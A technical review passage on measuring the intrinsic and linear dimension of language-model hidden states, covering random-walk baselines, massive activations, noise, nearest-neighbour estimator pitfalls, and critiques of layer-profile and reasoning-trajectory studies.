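Both the baseline and the correction assume independent points, but the tokens of a response are not independent. We can use a random walk as the opposite extreme. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyses random walks to interpret plots of how a network's parameters move during training.

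Each position in the walk is the last position plus a random step:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t.$$

If a random walk has far fewer steps than its space has dimensions, the steps are almost perpendicular to one another. The walk's position along its $k$-th principal component then follows a cosine wave that completes $k$ half-cycles between the first step and the last. Taking the difference between successive positions recovers the steps, and it shrinks a wave with $k$ half-cycles over $n$ steps to about $\pi k/n$ of its size. The steps are pure noise and contain all the waves in equal strength, so the $k$-th wave in the walk must have an amplitude proportional to $1/k$ and a variance proportional to $1/k^2$.

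Since $\sum_k 1/k^2 = \pi^2/6$, the share of the variance along component $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The sum of $1/k^4$ is $\pi^4/90$, which gives

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2} = \left(\frac{36}{\pi^4}\cdot\frac{\pi^4}{90}\right)^{-1} = \frac{90}{36} = 2.5.$$

A random walk can be free to move in thousands of directions and still appear low-dimensional under PCA. The first component holds about 60% of the variance, and the first 12 hold about 95%. These percentages don't depend on the number of steps or dimensions, as long as both are large.

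Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the result closely matched the theory. They also show that plotting the walk on any two of its principal components gives a smooth, regular curve, which is an arc for the first two. An arc in a PCA plot of a response is therefore weak evidence that the model is following a structured path. Adding a constant drift to the walk lowers the dimension count further, because the first component aligns with the drift over a long walk.

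Hidden states probably do not wander this freely. Each position starts from the embedding of its own token, not from the hidden state before it. A walk with a pull towards the centre is more realistic, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein treat that case as well. At each step the position keeps only a fraction $r$ of its previous value:

$$x_t = r\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t.$$

With $r = 0$ the points are independent, and with $r = 1$ we are back at the free walk. In between, points $s$ steps apart have a correlation of $r^s$. If the walk runs for much longer than its memory lasts, putting those correlations into the table of inner products gives

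$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+r^2}{1-r^2} + \frac{1}{D}.$$

For a random walk of 300 tokens in 3,584 dimensions, the participation ratio (PR) is about 170 when the correlation $r$ between consecutive states is 0.5 and about 31 when $r$ is 0.9, even though both walks use every direction equally. A lower PR for one response than for another may therefore mean only that its hidden states change more gradually from token to token.

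### A few enormous coordinates

A few coordinates in a transformer can have the same effect as the single eigenvalue of 100 in the earlier worked spectrum, which held the PR near 4 but barely affected $d_{0.95}$. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that every trained transformer examined so far has some coordinates whose values are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These massive activations occur at a single token position and hardly change between inputs.

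In the cloud of 300 independent points in 3,584 dimensions, coordinates have a typical size of 1. Setting one coordinate of one token to 1,000 raises the variance of that coordinate to about 3,300, nearly the total variance of all the others. The PR falls from 277 to about 4, while $d_{0.95}$ falls from 273 to about 250. TwoNN barely changes, because the altered token supplies only one of the 300 ratios.

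The estimate can therefore depend on whether the cloud includes the affected token, which is often the marker at the start of the text. A cloud of only generated tokens leaves that marker out, but one that also covers the prompt may include it.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) links large activations to low linear dimension counts in real models. The largest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B grow gradually to 30 or 40 in the final layers. In models with huge activations in their middle layers, one or two principal components are enough to capture between 50% and 90% of the variance in those layers. In models with gradual growth, it takes hundreds of components at every depth. A few coordinates could therefore give two models very different counts, even with the same texts and formula.

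The effect is sometimes weaker. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) examined 2,048 token vectors from 100 prompts. The largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average (1% to 17% across models), and the top five together held about 19%. Even so, a direction with a share $p$ of the variance limits the PR to $1/p^2$, regardless of the rest of the spectrum. The limit is 123 for a share of 9% and 35 for a share of 17%.

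Outliers can also persist across tokens. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) describes last-layer coordinates that take extreme values for most inputs and help the model predict frequent words. Centring removes the constant part of such a coordinate but leaves the part that varies. Some versions of the PR skip centring. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) sums the squared values on each coordinate instead of using the PCA variances, so its PR is 1 if all the other coordinates are zero, even when the remaining one never changes. This version also depends on the choice of axes. For the four points in the plane from the earlier example, it gives 2, while the standard PR is 1.22.

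These coordinates act as built-in biases for the attention blocks, and removing them can make a model worse. But a low PR that depends on them shows only that one direction has a large variance, not that the model has stopped using the others. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites a proof that extreme values in the residual stream compress representations in this sense. So a dip in PR in the middle layers may mark where massive activations are present rather than a stage at which the model simplifies its reasoning.

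### Noise

Noise here means variation in the hidden states that is unrelated to the structure a researcher wants to measure, such as the effects of incidental wording. Rerunning a language model on the same text adds little noise, because the hidden states are the same apart from rounding.

Noise that is very small in each direction can greatly inflate a linear count of dimensions. Suppose a cloud has ten directions with variance 1, and we add noise with variance 0.001 along each of 3,584 directions. The noise makes up about a quarter of the total variance. Given enough points, the PR rises from 10 to 18, while the threshold count rises from 10 to 2,905, because most of the noise directions are needed to reach 95% of the variance. With a noise variance of 0.01, the PR reaches 199. The PR is the safer of the two measures for this kind of noise, but the threshold count is safer when there are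 outlier coordinates.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a practical case in which each vocabulary token is represented by the average of its hidden states over many contexts. This average always has some error, which spreads over all directions and raises the PR towards the ambient dimension. The error grows with the variance of a token's hidden state across contexts. This variance differed by a factor of 700 among the models compared and tends to be higher in better models, so the raw PR would exaggerate their dimension the most.

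The remedy is to split the contexts into two halves, average each half separately, and take the covariance between the two sets of averages. The errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so they cancel on average. Chun and colleagues use the same method for brain recordings, with two trials for each stimulus. A single response contains only one measurement of each token, so this remedy does not apply directly to trajectories.

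In a space with thousands of coordinates, a little noise in each is enough to inflate the TwoNN estimate the way noise did on the spiral. Independent errors of about 0.01 in each of 3,584 coordinates would put two otherwise identical points about 0.85 apart. Rounding can have a similar effect. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a value near 8,000 is rounded to the nearest 32, so a massive activation can have a rounding error larger than every ordinary coordinate.

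Chun and colleagues tested TwoNN on a curved surface of known dimension with moderate noise, and it greatly overestimated the dimension. They then computed their corrected PR inside small balls around each point and averaged the results. This local PR approached the true dimension as the balls shrank to only four points each. On recordings from a macaque's visual cortex, where nobody knows the true dimension, the local PR was also much lower than the TwoNN estimate.

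### Neighbours that break the assumptions

Too few points make TwoNN underestimate the dimension. For a 100-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the estimate is about 43 from 300 points and only about 53 from 10,000. TwoNN assumes that density is constant between a point and its nearest neighbours, but in so many dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far enough away for the density to change.

Duplicates also lower the estimate. If two hidden states are identical, the distance to the nearest neighbour is zero and the ratio has no finite value. This can happen when a researcher samples several responses to one question, because the responses have identical hidden states up to the token where they diverge. Duplicates also occur in the output of the embedding lookup, where every prompt that ends in the same word has the same last vector.

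Near-duplicates can distort the estimate with no such warning. Suppose a tenth of the points in a ten-dimensional cloud have a near-copy, and their second neighbour is 100 times as far away as their first. The average logarithm of this distance ratio across the cloud rises from 0.10 to 0.55, and the maximum-likelihood estimate drops from 10 to 1.8. Discarding the largest 10% of ratios, as Facco and colleagues do, would remove these points, but if there were twice as many, half would remain and still distort the estimate.

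When a researcher pools tokens from 50 responses and the tokens cluster by response, a token's nearest neighbours may all come from its own response. TwoNN then estimates the local dimension of single trajectories, even though the pooled tokens are meant to represent the whole set of questions.

Within one trajectory, a token's two nearest neighbours may be the tokens just before and after it. In the random walk, both are one step away, and random steps in a high-dimensional space have almost the same length. The ratio of the two distances is therefore very close to 1, so TwoNN gives a high estimate. For a long walk the estimate is about $\sqrt{\pi D/2}$, or 75 for 3,584 dimensions. With 300 tokens it is about 64, because the first and last tokens have a neighbour on only one side. Dependence between tokens lowers the PR to 2.5 but leaves the TwoNN estimate about 25 times higher, though for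 this walk both are far below the true value.

In 1986, the physicist James Theiler proposed a remedy for dimension estimates made from time series of chaotic systems. When we search for the neighbours of token $t$, we ignore every token within $w$ positions of it, a range called the Theiler window. The remaining neighbours are close because the trajectory has returned to the same region, not because little time has passed. A sensible $w$ is longer than the stretch over which hidden states stay correlated, and several values are worth trying.

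The window helps only if the trajectory returns to regions it has already visited. A free random walk in a high-dimensional space never does, so with $w = 10$ each token's nearest permitted neighbours are the tokens 11 steps before and after it. These are again at almost equal distances, and the estimate hardly changes. A response of 300 tokens may also be too short to revisit many regions. Taking one token from each of many responses instead gives independent points, but they no longer describe a single trajectory.

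Facco and colleagues estimate the dimension on random subsets of decreasing size and look for a plateau. This subsampling helps with noise and also with dependence between tokens, because keeping one token in ten leaves the remaining tokens about ten positions apart on average. But noise and a shortage of points both make the estimate fall as the subset shrinks, so we can't tell from a fall alone which is responsible. In a favourable case, the estimate starts high because of noise, levels off at the dimension of the surface, and falls again when too few points remain. If it never levels off, the data do not support a single estimate of the dimension.

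### The Patnaik-Pearson dimension

Hadfield motivates the Patnaik-Pearson dimension with an argument about TwoNN. In a Gaussian cloud, the squared distance between two points is a weighted sum of squared random numbers. The statistician P. B. Patnaik had shown that a simpler distribution approximates such a sum, with the PR of the weights as its number of degrees of freedom. Hadfield shows that TwoNN should then return roughly this number. However, the weights are the variances of the cloud, while Hadfield's definition uses the singular values, so the argument supports the standard PR better than the Patnaik-Pearson dimension.

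Hadfield compares the new Patnaik-Pearson dimension with TwoNN only on artificial data, namely points in a plane and solid balls of 10 to 1,000 dimensions, and notes that TwoNN tends to underestimate known dimensions. The paper reports only the Patnaik-Pearson dimension for the activations of BERT and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, so we don't know whether the two measures agree on a real network.

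The measure also depends strongly on sample size. For the DeepSeek model's token embeddings, which have 1,536 coordinates, the estimated dimension rose from about half the ambient dimension with 1,536 tokens to more than nine-tenths with 20,000. Sampling alone would produce much of that rise. For independent points with equal variance in every direction, the same formula gives 72% of the ambient dimension at the smaller sample size and 98% at the larger.

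Hadfield then passed random samples of 2,000 token embeddings through the model. The dimension fell from about 1,200 to about 200 in the early layers, stayed there until about layer 20, and rose to around 500 by the end. The sample size was the same at every layer, so it cannot explain this pattern. Massive activations might explain it. The model belongs to the Qwen2.5 family, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* found some of the largest massive activations in that family. The inputs were random tokens, so the pattern is not evidence about reasoning.

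### Checks for a sound estimate

A reader can ask whether an estimate of the dimension of a model's activations passes these checks:

- It stays roughly the same when the researcher uses half the points. If the PR is more than about a fifth of the number of points, the bias-corrected version should accompany it.
- Comparisons between tasks, models or correct and incorrect answers use the same number of tokens per cloud, or adjust for response length.
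- A low PR for a trajectory is clearly below that of random sequences with the same length, width and correlation between neighbouring tokens.
- The result survives the removal of the first token and the clipping of the few coordinates with the most variance. *Latent Performance Profiling* clips five of them at three standard deviations from their mean.
- A nearest-neighbour estimate has a plateau over a range of subset sizes or neighbour ranks, after the researcher has removed duplicates.
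- For tokens from one response, the nearest-neighbour estimate does not depend on whether neighbours in time are allowed, or the researcher reports both values.
- The same code recovers the right answer on artificial clouds with the same number of points and coordinates, a similar amount of noise, and a known dimension close to the reported one.

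## Dimension across layers in 28 models answering multiple-choice questions

The simplest set of points to measure contains one hidden state for each question in a dataset, taken from the last token of the prompt. The points come from separate texts, so they do not drift gradually from one to the next, as points from successive tokens of a single response can. Estimating the dimension at every layer with the same questions gives a layer profile. Joshi and colleagues computed these profiles for 28 models and proposed that the dimension peaks near the layer where a model's answer settles.

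### The rise and fall in earlier work

Researchers already knew that dimension tends to rise and then fall across layers. In the protein models Valeriani and colleagues studied, the early peak took up roughly the first third of the network. Their three image transformers peaked at about 25, 28 and 32 dimensions, from the smallest model to the largest. In the two larger ones, dimension then fell to about 22 roughly 40% of the way through the network and rose again to a second, shallower peak. In an untrained image transformer, dimension stayed flat across layers. In a protein model they followed through training, the peak formed before dimension fell in the layers after it.

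Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a similar peak in five language models given ordinary text. They took 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a large mixed corpus called the Pile, and collected the hidden state at the last token. For each model, corpus and layer, they tried different ranks in GRIDE and picked one where the estimate was stable. The estimates were in the tens at most, although each hidden state had 4,096 coordinates. In four of the models, the high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, Meta's OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

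The dimension stayed low at every layer when the words of each corpus were shuffled. The peak therefore depends on coherent text and not just on which words occur. The activations are also arranged very differently at the peak than in the input layer, since passages that are nearest neighbours at the peak tend to be far apart in the input layer.

The two groups disagree about where in the profile meaning emerges. Valeriani and colleagues placed the most meaningful representations at the low point after the peak, where neighbouring points most often shared an image class or protein superfamily. Cheng and colleagues placed the start of semantic processing at the peak, because small classifiers trained on the hidden states began to recover grammatical and semantic properties there. Neither group gave the models questions to answer, so neither could link the profile to a decision.

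### One state per question, two places to measure it

Joshi and colleagues tested open-weight models ranging in size from Pythia 14M to Llama 2 13B. They used ten multiple-choice datasets: two on the sentiment of film reviews, two on cause and effect, one on grammar, one on news topics, and four groups of subjects from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Each dataset had between 872 and 7,600 questions. They shuffled the answer options so that favoring one letter would not help a model.

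At each layer, they estimated the dimension of two point clouds, one of MLP outputs and one of hidden states. Their main estimates come from GRIDE, using each point's 20th and 40th nearest neighbours. TwoNN and the MLE with 12 to 24 neighbours gave similar trends.

To find where the answer becomes available, they used a method called the logit lens. A model normally converts only its final hidden state into scores for the next token, by multiplying it by a table of weights called the unembedding matrix, $W_U$. The logit lens applies this step at an earlier layer $\ell$:

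$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell),$$

where LayerNorm rescales the hidden state. If the letter of the correct option gets the highest score among the options, the layer has answered that question correctly. The share of correct answers gives an accuracy for every layer. Joshi and colleagues computed it from the residual stream, because an MLP output is only one layer's addition.

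### The shape of the profile

At the MLP outputs, the dimension rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell towards the end. In the residual stream it changed more gradually. One reason to expect this is that hidden states at neighbouring layers share everything that earlier blocks added, whereas MLP outputs at neighbouring layers are separate vectors. What one block adds may barely change the distances between hidden states that already differ in other ways.

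But the dimension can peak sharply in the residual stream too. Cheng and colleagues found their peak there. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) also found one there when they gave models 9,181 MMLU questions. In Llama 3 8B, the dimension rose from about 2.5 after the first attention block to about 14 near layer 16, then fell sharply over the next three layers.

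Part of the rise probably comes from the prompt format. Every prompt in Joshi and colleagues' template ends with "Answer:", so the cloud of activations starts as nearly a single point and can spread out only as the attention blocks bring in information from the question. A shared ending cannot explain the peak that Cheng and colleagues found, because their passages stopped at arbitrary words.

Joshi and colleagues report dimensions between about 5 and 38, against widths that they give as 768 to 4,096. (Their full list of models is more varied, with 128 coordinates in the smallest Pythia and 5,120 in Llama 2 13B.) The gap between dimension and width is real, but the higher estimates may be well below the true values. Like TwoNN, GRIDE underestimates high dimensions when points are scarce, and in a dataset of 1,000 questions the 40 nearest neighbours of a point make up 4% of the cloud. We can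 work out roughly what GRIDE would return at these ranks for 1,000 points from a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction:

| True dimension | GRIDE estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 8 |
| 30 | about 17 |
| 100 | about 34 |

An estimate in the thirties could therefore come from a cloud with a hundred dimensions. This bias would make a peak look flatter, but it would not create one, since every layer has the same number of points.

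### Where accuracy jumps

Joshi and colleagues contrast two datasets. COPA has 1,000 questions about cause and effect, each with two options, such as which of two events is the more likely result of a woman betraying her friend. On COPA, the dimension of the MLP outputs peaked sharply, and accuracy rose markedly as the dimension fell. MMLU-STEM has 3,018 science and maths questions with four options each. Its dimension profile was flatter, without a prominent fall, and accuracy climbed steadily from layer to layer.

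They interpret this as a difference between reasoning and retrieving facts. The comparison doesn't isolate that difference, though, because the MMLU-STEM prompts are also about four times as long and offer twice as many options. Some STEM questions require calculation as well as recall.

They also report that on MMLU the steepest rise in accuracy always came after the peak in dimension. This is hard to reconcile with a flat dimension profile and a steady climb in accuracy. Both could be true if the peak is low and the climb slightly uneven, but then small fluctuations could determine where the peak and the steepest rise fall. The contrast with COPA also disappears at the last layer. Although dimension fell more sharply on COPA, the final MLP outputs had an average dimension of 19.2 there and 16.0 on MMLU-STEM, across the 19 models in their accuracy tables. All ten models that scored clearly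 above chance on COPA had a higher final dimension there than on MMLU-STEM.

### Arithmetic in the Pythia models

The order was different when the model had to produce a number. Joshi and colleagues gave the Pythia models prompts that asked for the sum or product of two numbers, one from 0 to 99 and the other from 1 to 50. The correct answer had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, not just the three other answer letters. They also measured ten of the training checkpoints that EleutherAI published for each model, and saw the rise and fall emerge as training went on.

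In the larger Pythia models, accuracy started to rise just after the dimension of the residual stream reached a low point, whereas in the multiple-choice tests it rose after a high point. Joshi and colleagues regard the two patterns as compatible and describe the arithmetic transitions as more gradual. But if accuracy can start to rise near either a high or a low point, the dimension alone does not identify the layer where a model begins to produce correct answers.

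Part of the mismatch may come from the choice of vectors, since the clearest peaks in the multiple-choice tests were at the MLP outputs. The number of possible answers may also matter. With only two or four answer letters, a model can give many questions similar activations once it has an answer, but in the addition problems it has to keep 149 possible sums apart. Dimension might therefore fall as an answer forms in the multiple-choice tests and rise in the addition problems, even if the model reaches the answer in a similar way.

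The arithmetic prompts also show that intrinsic dimension need not equal the number of things that vary in the input. Only two numbers change between prompts for the same operation. Yet Joshi and colleagues' estimates for their template tasks started at about 5, in the same general range as their other estimates. The estimate would be two only if the model placed the numbers smoothly, with 41 next to 42. If the model treats them as separate symbols, it can scatter them in many directions.

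### Does the peak mark a decision?

Joshi and colleagues support their proposal with two findings. In most of their models, dimension peaks as accuracy rises or slightly before. They also report that dimension rises and falls only where accuracy climbs well above the baseline. A model that guesses has no correct decision to reach, so its flat profile would be a useful control.

Joshi and colleagues call their evidence correlational. One could test for a causal link by altering the hidden states at the peak, for example by removing some of the directions in which they vary, and checking whether the model still answers correctly. Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of test on the curve that tracks line length, but Joshi and colleagues did not.

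The model may also compute its answer before the jump in accuracy, which marks the point where the answer becomes readable with the logit lens. The lens uses the unembedding matrix, which normally takes final-layer hidden states as input. An earlier layer may already encode the answer in directions that the matrix does not pick up, and a later layer may only move it into directions that the matrix does pick up.

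Other results weaken the proposal further. Cheng and colleagues found a peak when there was no question to answer. One could call every next-token prediction a decision, but then the peak would not be specific to answering questions. Doimo and colleagues found no peak in dimension in Llama 2 7B. Its hidden states still changed how they grouped together in the middle layers, as in the other models, so that transition can happen without a peak.

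On COPA, nine of the 19 models scored within two points of chance, and their final MLP outputs had an average dimension of 17.2, compared with 21.0 for the ten that did better. If compression came with a decision, we might expect the opposite, with models that can do the task ending at a lower dimension than models that guess. The comparison is not conclusive, because a better model's dimension could peak higher and fall further while still ending higher. The better models also tend to be larger and newer.

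Joshi and colleagues calculated the following Pearson correlations between final-layer dimension and accuracy. A negative value means that models with a lower dimension tended to be more accurate.

| Dataset | Six Llama models | All models above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | −0.36 | −0.02 |
| COLD (cause and effect) | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | −0.67 | −0.81 |
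| SST2 (sentiment) | −0.72 | −0.66 |
| AG News (topics) | −0.71 | −0.28 |
| MMLU STEM | −0.31 | 0.04 |
| MMLU Humanities | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | −0.08 | 0.25 |
| MMLU Other | −0.44 | 0.06 |

With only six models, a Pearson correlation must exceed 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. None in the Llama column does, though the rank correlation for SST2, at −0.94, would be significant. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the link disappears once they include every model above the baseline. That is true for COPA and MMLU, but the correlation stays strong for COLD and the two sentiment datasets. A low final dimension may therefore accompany higher accuracy on some simple two-option tasks, but it is not a general sign of a good model. Joshi and colleagues also suggest that larger models end with a lower dimension, but in the GPT-2 family the final dimension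 on COPA rose from 15.4 in the smallest model to 18.0 in the largest.

### Could the late fall come from the answer letters?

Dimension might fall in the late layers simply because states for very different questions move closer together when they share an answer letter, rather than because of reasoning. Once a model has chosen B, its hidden state has to make B the likely next token, whatever the question was about.

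Doimo and colleagues found a shift of this kind using an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. In the first half of the network, the groups matched the subjects of the questions. With five worked examples in the prompt, more than 80% of the points in 75 of the 77 groups at layer 4 of Llama 3 8B came from one subject. In the second half, the groups came to match answers instead, most clearly in models they had trained further on the task. After layer 16, near the peak in dimension, the number of groups in Llama 3 8B dropped to between 10 and 20.

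However, grouping by letter would not by itself lower a nearest-neighbour estimate such as GRIDE's. Suppose the late hidden states form four tight groups, one for each letter. The differences between the groups span at most three directions, so if the groups are far apart, the participation ratio falls to about three or less. GRIDE would measure the variation within a group, because with hundreds of questions per letter, a point's 40 nearest neighbours all share its letter. Moving the groups further apart or shrinking each one evenly would not change the estimate. It would fall only if the states within a group varied in fewer ways, for example because the model stopped passing on details of the question that no longer affect the answer.

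The final dimensions are also too high for the activations to encode only the answer letters. The relative probabilities of four letters take three numbers to specify, and those of two letters take one. The lowest dimension in the accuracy tables of Joshi and colleagues is 9.4, for Llama 3 8B Instruct on film reviews with two options. If the number of options set the final dimension, COPA, which has two options, would end lower than MMLU-STEM, which has four, but it ends higher.

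The letters may still contribute indirectly to the late fall, since a one-letter answer lets the model discard most of the question. One could test this by asking the same questions with lettered options and then with the answer written out in words. If the fall shrank or vanished in the second version, the fall in the first would reflect the answer format more than the difficulty or kind of reasoning. The arithmetic results are only weak evidence of such an effect because those tests changed the questions as well as the format.

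### Worked examples in the prompt

Researchers often use few-shot prompting, putting a few solved questions before the one they want answered. The resulting improvement, which happens without changing the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Joshi and colleagues found that more examples lowered the dimension at the last layer, especially at the MLP outputs, and that in accurate models the dimension peaked at an earlier layer and fell more steeply. In arithmetic tests with up to 50 examples, the larger Pythia models, except the 2.8B model, generally became more accurate as their final-layer dimension fell. Some smaller models lost accuracy after a certain number of examples.

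Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, got a different result when they averaged the dimension over all layers. They applied TwoNN to the last-token hidden states of 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 0 to 20 examples in each prompt. The average dimension tended to rise up to about five to ten examples, then levelled off or declined. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, it peaked at five examples.

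The results of Doimo and colleagues suggest that both findings could hold, with examples raising the dimension in the middle layers and lowering it near the end. In Llama 3 8B, five examples raised the peak from 14 to 16.5. In the last part of the network, the dimension gradually declined with examples but rose again without them. This does not fully reconcile the findings, because Janapati and Ji found a higher dimension at every layer with five or more examples than with none. However, they measured hidden states, whereas the fall that Joshi and colleagues reported was clearest at the MLP outputs.

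Janapati and Ji also suggest choosing the number of examples at which average dimension peaks, because accuracy there was at or near its highest in five of six experiments. But accuracy usually levelled off as they added examples, so many other choices would also have given close to the highest accuracy.

Janapati and Ji drew the examples at random for each prompt, so prompts differed in their examples as well as their questions, and this extra variation can add dimensions. They checked whether reusing examples across prompts had caused the levelling-off, and found the same pattern when no two prompts shared any. That check does not measure how much of the initial rise came from the varied examples, which would require putting the same examples in every prompt.

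### Fine-tuning against in-context learning

Instead of putting examples in the prompt, researchers can fine-tune a model by training it further on the task, which changes its weights. Doimo and colleagues and Janapati and Ji both compared the two approaches with Llama 3 8B on MMLU and reached opposite conclusions. Doimo and colleagues found that the dimension peaked highest after fine-tuning, at 21, compared with 16.5 for five examples. Janapati and Ji found that prompts with five or more examples gave a higher dimension than fine-tuning at every layer. They found the same pattern across eight datasets and four models, and the fine-tuned models stayed close to the originals in dimension.

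At least three differences between the experiments could explain this:

- **The scale of the estimate.** Janapati and Ji used each point's two nearest neighbours, while Doimo and colleagues used the 16th and 32nd. Small differences between prompts affect the first estimate more. When Janapati and Ji compared TwoNN with an MLE that used 50 neighbours, the two had a correlation of only 0.7.
- **The choice of examples.** Doimo and colleagues drew on a pool of five examples for each subject, so prompts on the same subject had much of their text in common. Janapati and Ji sampled from 1,000 training questions, which made the prompts more varied.
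- **The amount of training.** Doimo and colleagues trained until accuracy was similar to that with five examples. Janapati and Ji trained on 1,000 questions for four passes through the data. In longer runs of 15 passes, they found that the dimension generally rose in the later stages, so a comparison made at another point could come out differently.

Janapati and Ji's results also count against a simple link between dimension and accuracy. Averaged over their four models, accuracy on SST2 was 94% with fine-tuning and 83% with ten examples. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 71% with fine-tuning and 52% with ten examples. Fine-tuning was more accurate and had the lower dimension, yet during fine-tuning, accuracy sometimes improved as the dimension fell and sometimes as it rose. On QQP, they also found that the usual rise and fall across layers did not appear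 consistently in the fine-tuned models, or in the original models with one example or none.

The tables of Joshi and colleagues also cover base models and the versions that Meta, their developer, trained further to follow instructions. The final-layer dimension was lower in Llama 3 8B Instruct than in Llama 3 8B on all nine datasets in the tables. On MMLU-STEM, it fell from 14.8 to 12.7, while accuracy was almost unchanged, at 50.1% for the base model and 50.4% for Instruct. From Llama 2 7B to its Chat version, the dimension rose on all nine datasets, and accuracy on MMLU-STEM rose from 31.4% to 35.7%.

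## Generated responses that appear to occupy fewer than ten dimensions

The multiple-choice experiments used one hidden state per question, taken before the model wrote anything. Ma and colleagues instead let models write full responses and estimated the dimension of each response's trajectory. In the final layers they often found fewer than ten dimensions, even though the hidden states of their largest model have 8,192 coordinates. They conclude that a model reasons by confining its activations to a small part of the available space.

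### From a response to one number

Ma and colleagues tested open models from four families: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion), Google's Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion), and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5, 14 and 32 billion). DeepSeek made the last family by training Qwen models on reasoning text from its larger R1 model. The prompts were questions from MMLU-Other, the part of MMLU that covers subjects such as medicine, nutrition, marketing and accounting. Many of these questions test recall more than reasoning. They served only to make the models generate text, and the measurements did not use the answers.

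Each model generated one response of up to 15,000 tokens per prompt. The sampling temperature was 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely to be chosen. Ma and colleagues centred the trajectory at each layer, applied TLE with 20 neighbours, averaged the local estimates over the trajectory and then combined the results across prompts. They compared models using only the final layer.

The paper's methods section gives the formula for the tight-localities estimator, which *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) traces to a 2019 paper by Laurent Amsaleg and colleagues. As printed, the formula adds two logarithms for each pair of points in a neighbourhood but divides by roughly the number of pairs, so software that followed it literally would return about half the true dimension. It is unclear whether the paper's software did this. A factor of two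 would matter for a claim of "fewer than ten" dimensions, but it could not reduce two hundred dimensions to ten.

### Low dimension, but not better reasoning

The estimated dimension fell quickly with depth and then levelled off, often below ten. Newer models settled at low values more quickly and consistently than older or weaker ones. Trajectories were low-dimensional for every kind of question in the set.

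For comparison, Ma and colleagues estimated the dimension of each model's vocabulary embeddings, the starting vectors the model looks up for its tokens. They report that this dimension, which they call $D_{\text{world}}$, was close to the ambient dimension. They call the dimension of the response trajectories $D_{\text{stim}}$. They argue that if the embeddings fill the space and the trajectories do not, the low dimension must arise while the model works on the question and cannot be a limit built into the model.

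Models with a lower $D_{\text{stim}}$ did not reliably reason better. In the examples that Ma and colleagues plot, the most compressed models scored about the same as less compressed ones, or worse. The researchers therefore looked for a second quantity to distinguish a compact trajectory that is useful for reasoning from one that has merely collapsed.

### Information volume and the reasoning health score

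They call the second quantity information volume. For a response of $T$ tokens from a model with $d$ coordinates per hidden state, let $Z$ be the matrix with one centred hidden state in each column. Then

$$V = \frac{1}{2} \log \det\left(I + \frac{d}{T} Z Z^\top\right).$$

The matrix $ZZ^\top/T$ is the covariance matrix of the trajectory, so we can rewrite $V$ in terms of the PCA variances:

$$V = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \log(1 + d\lambda_i).$$

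A direction with no variance adds nothing to the sum, and the amount a direction adds grows only logarithmically with its variance, so $V$ is largest when the variance is spread over many directions.

This makes $V$ closer to a linear count than to an intrinsic dimension. The curve from earlier that bends through 200 directions, with a variance of 1/2 along each, has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a $V$ of about 462. A straight line with the same total variance also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its $V$ is about 5.

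In every model, $V$ rose with depth while the dimension fell. Ma and colleagues interpret this as focusing, with deeper layers suppressing irrelevant variation and amplifying variation that matters for the task. They then combined all three quantities into a "reasoning health" score:

$$H = \log(D_{\text{world}}) \cdot \frac{V}{\exp(0.1\, D_{\text{stim}})}.$$

- $\log(D_{\text{world}})$ rewards a model whose vocabulary embeddings vary in many ways. The logarithm keeps this term from dominating.
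- $V$ rewards trajectories that keep a lot of variation.
- The exponential penalises trajectories with a high intrinsic dimension. Each extra dimension lowers $H$ by about 10%, and ten extra dimensions lower it by 63%.

Ma and colleagues used the constant 0.1 for all models and report that they chose it in advance. On every benchmark, the rank correlation between $H$ and public leaderboard scores was above 0.9, higher than the correlation for intrinsic dimension alone or combined with $V$.

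### The case for focused reasoning

The strongest argument for their interpretation combines these results. A model that answers questions about both tax law and virology must be able to represent many distinctions. Most are irrelevant to any one question, and a trajectory that kept drifting along them would stray from the problem. A trajectory that barely moved would also fail, because the intermediate steps of a solution have to differ from one another. Good reasoning should therefore show a low intrinsic dimension, a large $V$ and a rich underlying vocabulary. This would explain why low dimension appears in both strong and weak models and cannot be used by itself to rank them.

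The evidence covers four model families and model sizes that vary more than a hundredfold. The score is computed without answer keys, but it ranks the models in nearly the same order as benchmarks do. Ma and colleagues also divided the prompts into 13 question types and added the types one at a time. $D_{\text{stim}}$ grew as the questions became more varied, but more slowly in models with a higher $D_{\text{world}}$. We would expect this if a rich vocabulary lets a model handle new subjects without spreading its reasoning over more dimensions.

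### What shuffling could show

To check that the low dimension reflects structured reasoning, Ma and colleagues report that they shuffled the order of the tokens within each trajectory and recomputed the dimension and $V$. They say their controls did not reproduce the stable, compact manifolds, but they give no figures.

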